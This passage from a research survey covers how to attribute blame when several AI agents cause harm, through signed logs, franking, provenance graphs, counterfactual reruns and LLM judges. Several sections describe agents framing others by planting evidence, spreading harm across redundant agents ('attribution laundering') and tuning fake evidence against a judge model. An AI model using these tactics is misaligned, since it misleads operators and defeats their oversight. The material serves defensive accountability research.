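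Another solution is to make the model itself repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted calculations that don't depend on how many requests are running together. *CoRun* (2026) tested a different method on three models, with 32 prompts each. Every prompt produced the same output alone as in a batch of 32. But the outputs were at most eight tokens long, whereas an agent's run can contain millions.

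A witness can also allow for small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's output with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same seed. Within 300 tokens, this method could detect almost perfectly when a provider had substituted a cheaper, less precise version of the model. A mismatch is then statistical evidence rather than proof, so the guarantee that nobody will ever blame a correct node is replaced by a low error rate. The witness also needs a copy of the model. Companies that sell access to closed models don't usually share copies, so the vendor may be the only possible witness for those models.

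All these methods depend on what the companies recorded at the time:

| What to record | Why a witness needs it |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including standing instructions and tool definitions | A missing sentence could change the reply |
| The model requested and the model the vendor reported using | The same name may refer to different versions over time |
| The settings and seed actually sent | The vendor may not have received the ones the company intended |
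| Every reply from the model and its tools | A tool may give a different answer later |
| The starting state of files and other systems | The agent may have changed them |
| The order and time of events | Two events could have happened in either order |

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a system that records both model names, along with the full context of each call. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a list of stored tool replies is not enough if the agent makes a different request during the replay, so witnesses also need a rule for that case. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents, does not guarantee exact replay of models that run on a vendor's servers, because the vendor may change them.

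Sharing the seed lets anyone who receives it predict later random choices, as Backes, Fiore and Mohammadi (2013) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Accountable Computation*. If D were negotiating a price, the shop could use the seed to predict D's next offer. The supplier could avoid this by using a new seed for each negotiation and revealing it only afterwards.

Even a perfect replay may not answer the shop's question. In PeerReview, a node is faulty only if it departs from its reference software. If D's approved model misread an email and told B to delete the file, the replay would match and the supplier would appear to have done nothing wrong. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that auditors could instead check a log against written rules. For example, auditors would need only the signed messages to check the rule "A supplier's agent may not ask for a file to be deleted".

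### What a fair judge must do

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, give a general definition that a designer can use to test whether a system holds its participants accountable. The definition involves a judge, which is a procedure that examines the evidence and may state a verdict. The designer first writes rules of the form

$$\alpha \Rightarrow \psi$$

Here $\alpha$ means that a goal has failed, and $\psi$ is the verdict the judge must then reach. For example, $\alpha$ might be "the two logs contain different versions of a message". The verdict $\mathrm{dis}(D)$ means D is dishonest, and $\mathrm{dis}(B) \lor \mathrm{dis}(D)$ means at least one of B and D is dishonest.

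The judge must meet two conditions, whatever the dishonest parties do:

- **Fairness.** The probability that the judge states a false verdict is negligible, so it practically never blames an honest party.
- **Completeness.** If a goal fails, the judge reaches a verdict at least as strong as the rule requires, except with a small probability $\delta$.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. A judge that never blames anyone is perfectly fair, and one that always blames everyone is complete.

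A verdict can also meet both conditions and still be unhelpful. If B and D keep separate unsigned logs that disagree, "the shop or the supplier is lying" is fair and complete, but both companies already knew that. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) distinguishes such group verdicts from stronger ones that identify a particular party. Signed receipts would let a judge reach the stronger verdict about the disputed message.

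Küsters and colleagues tested protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions against the definition. They found that one was unusable in practice and proposed a fix.

However, this definition counts a party as dishonest if it may depart from the rules, whether or not it caused the harm. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) points out that the definition does not formally require the judge to leave parties whose departures were irrelevant out of the verdict. If the supplier had altered D's software to save disk space, a verdict against the supplier could count as fair even if the change had nothing to do with the deletion.

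The evidence a judge can see also matters. Graf and colleagues describe public judges, which use only public information, and local judges, which belong to one participant and can also use its private data. In an online election, a voter can see that her ballot is missing from the public list, but an outsider may not know that she cast one. However, a local judge may lie for its owner. A third option is an outside auditor to whom both sides show their private evidence. This would suit companies with trade secrets, and an independent attribution body could act as the auditor.

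### Signing for a group without trusting its manager

Companies may want their agents to prove that they belong to an approved group without revealing which member they work for. Group signatures allow this, and a manager can identify the signer if something goes wrong. In the simplest designs the manager creates every member's key, so it could sign as any of them. Stronger designs prevent this:

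1. The supplier creates its own secret key and never shows it to the manager. It signs its application to join with its ordinary company key.
2. The manager certifies the new key without learning the secret.
3. When D signs a message, the signature contains the supplier's identity in encrypted form, along with a mathematical proof that the signer holds a certified key.
4. In a dispute, the manager decrypts the identity and publishes a proof that it did so correctly, which anyone can check.

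To frame the supplier, the manager would need either the supplier's secret key or a false proof that passes the check. The manager has neither if the cryptography is sound.

A dishonest manager could still enrol a company that doesn't exist and sign messages in that company's name, which would leave investigators with no real culprit. It could also secretly identify honest signers.

### Reporting a message without being able to invent it

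Encryption creates a different problem. Suppose B and D communicate through a platform that can't read their messages. If B reports that D sent a malicious instruction, the platform can't tell whether B made it up. Message franking, which Facebook introduced for encrypted chats in 2016, solves this:

1. D's software picks a random key and uses it to calculate a code from the message. It puts the random key inside the encrypted message and the code outside.
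2. The platform can see the code but not the message. It calculates a tag from the code, the sender's account and the time, using a secret key of its own, and delivers the tag with the message.
3. B's software decrypts the message and checks it against the code. If they don't match, it rejects the message.
4. To report D, B gives the platform the message, the random key, the code and the tag. The platform checks that they all match.

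B can't invent a message, because it would have to find one that matches a code the platform has already tagged. B's software rejects any message that doesn't match its code, so D can't send an instruction that B will accept but be unable to report.

An ordinary signature would also prevent B from inventing messages, but B could then show D's private messages to anyone and prove they were real. With franking, only the platform can check the tag. This protects D's privacy but lets the platform frame D, since it could create a valid tag for a message D never sent. The tag also identifies only an account, so it can't show which of the supplier's agents wrote the message. B can still mislead the platform by reporting one genuine message without the rest of the conversation.

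### The Australian framework

The framework that Reid and colleagues prepared for the Australian government in August 2026 covers three settings: one organisation that governs all the agents, several organisations whose agents meet under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the second setting, they warn of a "broken attribution chain", in which each company has records of its own agents but nobody can join them up. Their remedy has three parts:

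- a shared identity system, so that any participant can check which principal an agent belongs to
- a shared log that reveals tampering
- records of each company's own agents, signed by that company

Without shared identities, investigators could trace an action to an agent that no participant admits to owning. The signed records cover actions inside each company, such as B's deletion, for which the supplier has no receipt. A company can still sign a false record, but it can't later deny signing it.

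Honest records can also conflict because the companies use words differently. To D, "delete the old price list" might mean removing the outdated rows, while to B it means removing the file. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree on what important words mean, and that agents confirm the terms of a transaction before committing to it. If B had replied "I will delete all of `rates.csv`", D could have objected. If D had agreed, its signed confirmation would be good evidence against the supplier.

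A shared log that contains whole messages is a serious privacy risk, because competitors could read each other's prices and customer details. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can't undo a leak once the data reaches another organisation. They suggest that agents use placeholders instead of real customer details in ordinary messages. Companies could do the same in the log.

Companies could also put only digests of their messages in the shared log and reveal the messages themselves in a dispute. They would need to add a random value to each message before hashing it, or a competitor could discover a price by hashing every likely price until one matched. The log would still show how often two companies dealt with each other.

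To detect agents that collude on prices, Reid and colleagues propose that companies monitor their agents' messages and reasoning, and that the agreement require them to share the monitoring data. But an agent's reasoning may contain what its company most wants to hide, such as the highest price it would pay.

### Anonymous agents in China

He and colleagues describe a system that hides an agent's principal from the companies it deals with but lets the state find out. It splits the information between two government agencies:

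| Who | What they hold |
|---|---|
| A service that the agent uses | Proof that the agent belongs to a verified principal, and the agent's public identifier |
| State Information Center | The link between the agent and a reference number |
| Ministry of Public Security | The link between the reference number and a person |

If D belonged to a person in this system, the shop would keep a record of each call that required proof of identity. To find D's principal, a legal authority would first order the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then order the ministry to identify the person. Neither agency can do this alone, so a thief who broke into one of them would get only one of the two records needed to identify the principal.

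He and colleagues acknowledge the system's privacy risks. A state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone, and only law and policy prevent it from doing so improperly. The agencies do not notify the person identified. Auditing a whole trace requires combining both halves, which the system is designed to prevent. The State Information Center can also link all of one person's agents to each other, and services that pool their records can follow an agent from one service to the next. An agent that books appointments for one household may reveal its owner through its behaviour alone.

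The system also makes it harder for victims to get redress. If D deceived the shop, the shop could not find out who was behind D without starting a legal process. That process might still not identify the instance that acted, because sub-agents can share their parent's key, which makes their signatures look the same.

He and colleagues argue that nobody can frame an innocent principal because an attacker can't forge the link between a person and an agent, though they acknowledge that this depends mainly on the step that creates the link. Their argument is convincing against an outsider but weaker against a dishonest official at the agency that records the links. They also concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better. They built and operate the system, and they wrote their account before a public launch planned for the third quarter of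 2026, so it contains no evidence of how the system works in practice.

### What the law requires

The logging duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties start in December 2027 (postponed from August 2026) for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

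An agent that updates a shop's prices would not normally count as high-risk, so these duties probably would not cover B or D. Where the duties do apply, each company keeps its own log. The three articles do not require companies to sign their logs or exchange receipts, so two companies could both comply and still hold contradictory records.

Poor records are also a problem for anyone who sues. Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, considers a case in which one company's agent passes a task to a second company's agent, which passes it to a third. If the agents' combined actions cause harm, the victim has to show what each company contributed. Without a record of what the agents passed to each other, this is nearly impossible, and a court has no good basis for dividing the blame. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies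 that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't settle which of the three companies should pay.

Srinivasan proposes a legal duty to log every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. She also proposes a rule for dividing liability. One version would presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer can show otherwise.

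That presumption would give the coordinating agent's developer a strong reason to keep good records, but the other companies might benefit from keeping none. A court could instead presume that any company that failed to log a handoff was at fault. The rule would need an exception for records that someone else destroyed, because otherwise an agent could frame a company by deleting its logs.

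## Can the cause be traced when several agents contributed?

An operator can often trace the cause by changing one agent's contribution, rerunning the others and checking whether the damage still happens. Reading the log is much less reliable, even when the log is complete and unaltered. AI models that read logs to find the agent responsible often pick the wrong one, and most tests of these models include only honest mistakes, not attempts to frame another agent.

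Suppose that in the deleted price table example, agent A searches the code for programs that use `rates.csv`. The search finds one, the billing job, but A reports that no program uses the file. C reads the report and adds "delete `rates.csv`" to the shared task list. B reads the list and deletes the file. A signed log can prove that B ran the command, but an operator who shuts down B and keeps A has probably removed the wrong agent.

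Agents often fail because of what they inherit from earlier work. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a test in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in one repository. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct repository, but only 36.5% when they started from the repository as the earlier fixes had left it.

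### Drawing the provenance graph

A provenance graph shows where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. Arrows run from each piece of data to the actions that used it, and from each action to whatever it produced. The example gives this chain:

| Action | What it used | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| A searches the code | The repository | Search results that list the billing job |
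| A writes a report | The search results | "No program uses `rates.csv`" |
| C updates the task list | A's report | "Delete `rates.csv`" |
| B runs the delete command | The task list | A repository without `rates.csv` |
| The billing job runs | The repository | An error |

The investigator starts at the error and follows the arrows backwards, comparing what went into each action with what came out. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) places the origin of the error at the action whose inputs were valid but whose output was wrong. The investigator keeps going back as long as an earlier mistake explains the bad output. Here, B acted according to the list, and C's entry followed from the report. A had correct search results and wrote a false report, so the mistake started with A.

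The rule identifies the false statement but doesn't show whether A lied or misread the results. It can also understate C's responsibility. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that checks whether each agent used the information it received as the task required. If C's instructions were to confirm that a file is unused before listing it for deletion, C made a mistake too.

Many logs don't contain enough information to trace how one agent influenced another. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) points out that ordinary logs record what agents said to each other but not how information flowed between them. The operator therefore has to record what each agent read as well as what it wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a benchmark with such full records, which improved attribution by up to 76% compared with records of the agents' outputs alone.

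Sometimes the software that passes an agent's command to a tool causes the failure by changing the command. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 failures and found that 56 arose this way. An AI judge that read the whole log blamed the model in 97 of the 102. If B had asked to delete `rates_old.csv` and the software had shortened the name, only a record of the command the tool received would clear B.

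An arrow in the graph is good evidence that B read the task list, provided a recorder outside the agents logged the reading. If the agents declare their own sources, C can cite a report that A never wrote. Even an accurate arrow doesn't prove that the list changed what B did.

### Changing one step and rerunning

A counterfactual test can provide that proof, or at least strong evidence. In the example it would work like this:

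1. Restore the files, the shared notes and the agents' memories to their state just before A wrote its report.
2. Rerun the agents several times without changing anything, to check that the deletion happens again.
3. Replace A's report with a true one and rerun the agents the same number of times.
4. Compare how often B deletes the file.

Language models behave partly at random, so the result is a difference between two frequencies. Suppose B deletes the file in 18 of 20 reruns with the false report and in 1 of 20 with the true one:

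$$P(\text{deletion} \mid \text{false report}) - P(\text{deletion} \mid \text{true report}) \approx 0.90 - 0.05 = 0.85$$

That is strong evidence that the report caused the deletion. *Causal Agent Replay* measures causes in roughly this way, but was validated only on synthetic cases.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should run such an experiment, since a person or model reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened earlier. The experimenter can also keep A's exact words but attribute them to someone else, to test whether the other agents relied on A's reputation. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, moving the same wrong claim between a model's own reasoning and a message from a user or tool changed the model's correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

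Step 2 matters because a restored state may differ slightly from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one five times. They used a fixed script instead of an AI model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference.

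None of these differences changed the final outcome, and nobody has measured how much they would affect an AI model. Still, an operator who sees five reruns agree could easily mistake them for accurate reproductions of the incident. Some incidents can't be reconstructed at all. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reconstructed 70 of 94 runs, and the other 24 printed values that changed every time.

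The rerun also has to start early enough. If A had both written the report and moved the billing code into an archive folder, replacing only the report would leave the code in the archive, and C might still conclude that nobody needed the file.

A positive result doesn't settle who deserves the blame, because many changes would have prevented the deletion. B could have checked the report, or the operator could have withheld permission to delete. *ReplayRCA* (2026) similarly notes that a change that repairs a failure need not correct its earliest cause. Researchers usually blame the "decisive" step, which *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest step at which correcting a single action would have prevented the failure. Here, that would be A's report. But choosing the earliest step is a convention, and an operator who expects B to check before deleting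 things could reasonably choose a different one.

### When either cause would have been enough

Now suppose C didn't rely on A's report, but independently told B to delete the file. Either message would have been enough to persuade B:

| Messages B receives | Does B delete the file? |
|---|---|
| Both | Yes |
| Only A's | Yes |
| Only C's | Yes |
| Neither | No |

If the operator removes only A's message or only C's message and reruns B, B still deletes the file. The test therefore clears both A and C, although B would have left the file alone if neither had sent its message.

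Guilty agents could exploit this without forging anything. Sardianos and colleagues describe a strategy they call "attribution laundering", in which an attacker spreads harmful acts across redundant agents so that no single agent appears necessary for the harm.

The remedy is to test combinations of causes and then divide the responsibility between them. One way to divide it is the Shapley value from game theory. The operator adds the messages one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one contributes. Whichever of A's and C's messages comes first causes the deletion and the other adds nothing, so each gets a share of one half. *Causal Agent Replay* can estimate these shares when causes interact.

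The shares alone can mislead, though. Suppose B instead deletes a file only if two agents ask. Each agent's Shapley value is again one half, but now either agent could have prevented the deletion by staying silent, whereas in the original case neither could. An operator should keep the table of results as well as the shares.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 20 messages there are more than a million combinations, and each needs several reruns. The operator can use the provenance graph to exclude messages that had no path to B.

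### Asking an AI model to find the culprit

Reruns take time and need a saved state, so many researchers have tried giving the log to an AI model instead. The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The tested methods had the model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly halve it to find the mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and only 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

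Methods have improved since then. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures whose causes the researchers established through reruns and deliberate faults. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that picks out the unusual parts of a log, then gives them to an AI judge. This raised accuracy by 11.2% for identifying the responsible agent and 7.7% for identifying the step.

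There is no single best score for 2026, because researchers use different benchmarks and ask different questions. These are results from Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, for models that had no special training on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Failures | Model | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, text-game runs | Deliberately inserted | GPT-4.1 | 58.8% |
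| Who&When Pro, text-game runs | Deliberately inserted | Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% |
| AFTraj | Deliberately inserted | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% |
| AFTraj | Natural | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% |

These results are much better than 14.2%, but a model that is wrong more than a third of the time can only suggest where to look and isn't reliable enough for deciding which agent to shut down.

Newer models aren't necessarily more careful judges. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* tested judges on 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones. Judges based on GPT-6 named a mistake in 46 of the failed runs, but also in 8 of the successful ones. Naming a mistake was therefore only weak evidence that a run had failed, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. OpenAI's o3 had the opposite problem and found no mistake in 13 of the 47 failed runs.

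Human experts are not a very reliable standard either. In the same study, a human annotator and an AI annotator gave exactly the same answer for only 15 of 30 failed runs. Reruns tested 10 of the steps the human had named, and at 5 of them the chance of success had not dropped. These results support the view in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) that many failures have several plausible explanations. They also argue that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one.

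### Votes, hypotheses and graphs

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asks the agents themselves to identify which component caused a failure. A separate model first lists every component that could have failed, including software, hardware and people. Each agent then reviews its own behaviour, notes anything odd it saw others do, and lists its suspects. In the full version, the agents read each other's reviews and question each other. Finally, they vote in private, and a program combines the votes.

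The researchers tested POIROT on Who&When and on their own benchmark, BLAME, which contains faults inserted into two simulated systems. One helps children relearn to walk with a robot, and the other has 12 agents trading on financial markets. The researchers also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones helped. The agents were more accurate when they reviewed their own behaviour independently. Sharing the reviews made them agree to blame the same agent, which was often innocent, and questioning each other did not correct this. Without the sharing and questioning, POIROT beat a single AI judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50 percentage points.

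This fits the AI Village vote, where agents unanimously convicted an innocent colleague after one of them announced a bad clue. Private voting keeps agents from copying each other, but it can't stop a guilty agent from lying in its review and voting against another agent. BLAME tests malfunctions rather than deliberate lying, so POIROT's results don't show how many liars the vote could tolerate.

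*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the type of mistake before the agent responsible. It turns each type of mistake on a list into a hypothesis, such as "an agent deviated from the task requirements". A model reads the whole log and decides whether it supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The model names an agent only if the log supports the hypothesis.

This order helps with mistakes that are visible only across several agents' records. B's record looks fine by itself, since B followed the task list, and C's looks fine too. A judge that asks whether any agent misreported its evidence has a reason to compare A's report with A's search results. But the method can find only the kinds of mistake on its list, so the judge won't consider whether an agent planted false evidence unless the list includes it.

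Graph-based methods can work without a large model reading long conversations. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026) represents each message as a point in a graph, with links between consecutive messages and between messages from the same agent. A small neural network takes as input how much each message differs from the rest of the conversation, passes this information along the links, and gives each agent a score. The links show who spoke when but not which information caused which action, so this is not a provenance graph.

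On Aegis-Bench, the benchmark it had trained on, the method scored 74.2 out of 100 for naming agents, compared with 40.3 for o3. On Who&When, which it had not trained on, it scored 37.9, compared with 53.1 for o3. An operator whose agents behave differently from those in the training data should expect results closer to those on Who&When.

### High scores for the wrong reason

Some scores also reward methods for blaming innocent agents. F1, the score used in the last comparison, combines the share of accusations that are right with the share of culprits found. Xu and Gao found that a rule that blames every agent scores 49.2 on Aegis, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the rule.

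*Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting one mistake. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the researchers kept a mistake only if it turned the success into a failure, so they know the cause much more reliably than an expert reading a log would.

However, the inserted mistakes have a recognisable style. Xu and Gao built a simple program that checks each step using only the words in that step. In the two groups of runs that recorded the agents' reasoning, it found 95% and 100% of the mistakes. In the second group, the text-game runs, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the mistake. Models trained on these runs found at least 99.7% of the mistakes, but that share fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps.

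If a judge has learned to suspect the last step with any reasoning, someone could frame an innocent agent just by deleting all the reasoning after one of its steps. Xu and Gao didn't test deliberate deception, but their result shows that changes with no bearing on guilt can completely alter a judge's answer.

### When reports already name a suspect

Investigators working across several companies may have to rely on reports from each company's agent instead of the full log. *Audit Without Verification* simulated this situation with supply chains of six agents. A fault entered at one of the first five, and each agent filed a report that could include a suspected origin. A separate AI model then acted as auditor.

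The agents' own suspicions were sometimes worthless, such as GPT-4.1 Mini's habit of blaming the first agent (95% of the time when the fault was a missing record). Accuracy alone doesn't expose such a habit, because it is right 20% of the time when five origins are equally likely, the same as random guessing. The study therefore also measured mutual information, which is how much an accusation reduces uncertainty about the true origin:

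$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $X$ is the true origin and $Y$ is the agent accused. If the accusation doesn't depend on the origin, then $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y)$, every logarithm is zero, and the accusation carries no information about the origin. Identifying one of five equally likely origins takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. GPT-4.1 Mini's accusations carried 0.046 bits, about 2% of that.

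The measure can also show that a wrong accusation is useful. An agent that always blamed the link right after the true origin would have zero accuracy, but its accusations would carry the full 2.3 bits, since anyone who knew about the habit could identify the origin.

The auditor mostly repeated what the agents suspected. In 95% of episodes, it named an origin that some agent had suggested. In the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, when no agent had suggested the true origin, the auditor found it in only 4.1% of episodes. When the same auditor read the original documents instead of the reports, it found the true origin in 60.3%.

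When the agents had not suggested the true origin, deleting only the clause that stated the suspected origin from the reports raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2%. When an agent's suggestion had been right, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. On these figures, deleting the clause improves overall accuracy if the agents fail to suggest the true origin more than about 26% of the time (14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7)). GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were also better auditors without a wrong suggestion, so the problem isn't limited to weaker models.

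In 7,996 episodes where the chain had no fault and no agent reported one, the auditor never accused anyone. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor accused an innocent party in 34.4% of episodes for one group of chains and 62.6% for the other. These false alarms were all honest mistakes, but an agent could deliberately file the same kind of report to frame another, and an auditor with no independent evidence would often repeat the accusation. An operator can reduce this risk by having the auditor reach a conclusion from the documents before it sees any agent's suspicions.

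### Shared memory that loses its sources

Agents often save facts in a shared memory for later runs. Suppose the memory contains the sentence "`rates.csv` is obsolete", with no author or date. B reads it and deletes the file. The provenance graph then ends at that sentence, and the operator can't tell whether A or C wrote it, or whether somebody uploaded it in a document months ago. If other agents have repeated the sentence in their own notes, several sources will also seem to agree.

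Missing sources can lead the operator to blame the model itself. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied 64 failures in which agents revealed data they should have kept private. In every case the true cause was a misleading document in the shared memory. They applied the three methods from Who&When and got three different patterns of answers:

| Method | What it blamed |
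|---|---|
| Halving the log | The model in all 64 cases |
| Reading the whole log at once | The memory in 32 cases, the model in 32 |
| Reading one step at a time | Ambiguous in all 64 cases |

An operator who believed the first method would retrain the model and leave the document in place, so the failures would return. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise warns operators against retraining a model when they should quarantine its memory. Ahad and colleagues also prove that a faulty model with a clean memory could have produced identical session logs, so studying the model's behaviour more carefully can't show whether the model or its memory is at fault.

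A counterfactual test did much better. Ahad and colleagues removed entries from the memory one at a time, starting with those the agents had retrieved most often, and reran the agents after each removal. They identified the first entry whose removal stopped the violation as the responsible one. The test succeeded in 21 of the 24 cases (87.5%) in which the violation could be reproduced, and it raised no false alarms in 14 cases without a harmful document. With only 14 such cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 19%.

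In the three failures, the model kept revealing the data after the document was gone, apparently because it had picked up the habit from earlier outputs still in the memory. The test also has trouble when several entries are each enough to cause the harm, as it does with two messages to B.

The rerun identifies the harmful entry but not who added it. To trace that, the memory needs to store a source with each entry, and software that the agents can't change should record it. Ahad and colleagues tested labels that marked documents from outside the organisation. An existing system lost its labels between sessions in 101 of 110 cases, whereas labels stored in the memory itself survived. But if an agent summarises an outside document, the summary can be labelled as internal. A summary should therefore keep the source labels of everything the agent used to write it.

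### Tests with dishonest agents

Most benchmarks for finding the culprit contain mistakes that nobody tried to hide. The failures in Who&When arose naturally, while Who&When Pro, Aegis and BLAME contain inserted faults. Xia and colleagues limit their method to failures that arise naturally and treat deliberate manipulation as a separate problem. Ahad and colleagues study deliberate attacks, but the attacker is someone who can upload a document, not one of the agents under investigation.

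*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. In the system it studies, agents with different owners each do part of a task and pass on the rest. One agent is malicious, and in some attacks it hides its role by getting an honest agent to deliver the harmful result or by altering the list of work already done. Every agent signs its actions. An auditor checks the signatures, then an AI model looks for suspicious behaviour in the signed record. The auditor detected 98% of attacks and blamed the right agent for them.

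This is encouraging for operators who can require signatures, because altering the list of completed work makes signed records contradict each other. But Laws and colleagues assumed that the malicious agent couldn't forge other agents' messages or work with an accomplice. The malicious agent's main aims were to spoil answers, waste resources or steal information, so the test doesn't show how the auditor would handle an agent mainly trying to get another one blamed.

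Results from honest mistakes are weak evidence of how well a judge can identify an agent that frames others, because the framer can choose its evidence to suit the judge. If the judge is a publicly available model, the framer can test fake evidence on it in advance and revise the evidence until the model blames the intended victim.

An average score could easily hide this weakness. Suppose a judge is right in 60% of honest failures but always blames the victim when an agent plants evidence. In 100 incidents, 10 of which involve planted evidence, it would be right 54 times, which looks only slightly worse than 60%. Operators who test a judge should therefore include incidents in which one agent has instructions to frame another, and report those results separately.

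## How does framing undermine oversight?

Framing leads operators to act against innocent agents, and it gives operators a reason to doubt good evidence against guilty ones. Operators can limit the damage by matching their response to how sure they are. Weak evidence can justify pausing an agent briefly but rarely justifies removing it permanently.

### What happens after a successful frame

Suppose, in the deleted price table example, C deletes `rates.csv` and plants evidence that convinces the operator B did it. The operator removes B and has no reason to keep looking, so C keeps running with the same permissions. Another deletion would then suggest that B was innocent, but C can wait, or frame A next time.

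The operator also loses a well-behaved agent, and the loss is greater if that agent was checking the others. In the six-agent experiment with a saboteur, an honest auditor built a log that timestamped every change. Getting that auditor removed would have rid the saboteur of the best source of evidence against it.

Retraining on false evidence can do more harm than removal, because it changes the model rather than one run. Suppose the operator trains the model to avoid whatever B did before the deletion, which was mostly reading the shared notes and running the tests. Future instances may then do less of both. If C runs the same model, the training doesn't correct whatever led C to plant the evidence, and could reinforce it if C's run counts as a success.

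Framing also makes true alarms less credible. Suppose ten real incidents a month each produce an alarm that names the right agent, and framers cause another 30 alarms that name innocent ones. Only a quarter of the alarms then name the right agent. An operator with time to check ten of them will catch two or three culprits on average instead of ten.

Finally, a guilty agent can claim that another agent framed it. An innocent agent would say the same, so the claim provides almost no evidence either way. But the operator's knowledge that agents sometimes plant evidence does weaken the case, and can cut the probability of guilt from 96% to 42%, as in the earlier example of a planted marker. The guilty agent benefits even if nobody planted evidence in its case.

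*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) draws on economics to describe two problems that make it hard for a supervising agent to detect framing. The supervisor sees the other agents' reports but not everything they read or did, and an agent whose goals differ from the supervisor's may gain by reporting selectively. Rauba and colleagues recommend closer monitoring to reveal hidden actions and tougher screening to reveal hidden goals. Their argument is theoretical and mostly concerns what agents report about themselves. But if a supervisor can't check an agent's account of its own actions, it can't check another agent's account of those actions either.

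### Why one aggressive party makes the others bolder

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled how uncertain attribution affects cyber attacks between states. The model has one defender and several potential attackers:

1. Chance gives at most one attacker an opportunity, and that attacker decides whether to attack.
2. The defender sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence about whether anyone attacked and who it was.
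3. The defender decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

An attacker gains $x$ from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. Retaliation is worth $y$ to the defender if the target is guilty and $y - 1$ if the target is innocent, where $y$ is less than 1. If the defender thinks an attacker is guilty with probability $\beta$, retaliating is worth $y - (1 - \beta)$ on average, so it retaliates when

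$$\beta > 1 - y$$

Framing an agent also weakens the deterrent against that agent's own misbehavior. A potential attacker may face retaliation even if it does nothing, so only the extra risk from attacking deters it. Likewise, if agent B would be blamed 30% of the time when innocent and 50% of the time when guilty, misbehaving adds only 20 percentage points to its risk of blame.

The main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose the defender retaliates against anyone it thinks is at least 40% likely to be guilty, and an ambiguous signal makes each of two attackers 50% likely to be guilty. If one becomes three times as likely to attack, the same signal makes it 75% likely to be guilty and the other only 25%. The other no longer faces retaliation after that signal, so it attacks more often. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country whose first instinct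 is always to retaliate against Russia and China gives North Korea and Iran impunity.

This doesn't escalate without limit, because suspicion depends on how aggressive each attacker is relative to the others. If all of them attack twice as often, each remains at least as suspect as before.

Baliga and colleagues also let one attacker imitate the others. This attacker tends to imitate those that are more aggressive or that are easier to detect, identify or imitate. An agent with a bad record and a distinctive commit format would be a good one to frame for the same reasons. Giving agents recognisable habits can therefore make them easier to frame, unless the habits are hard to copy, such as signing with a protected key.

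### When better detection backfires

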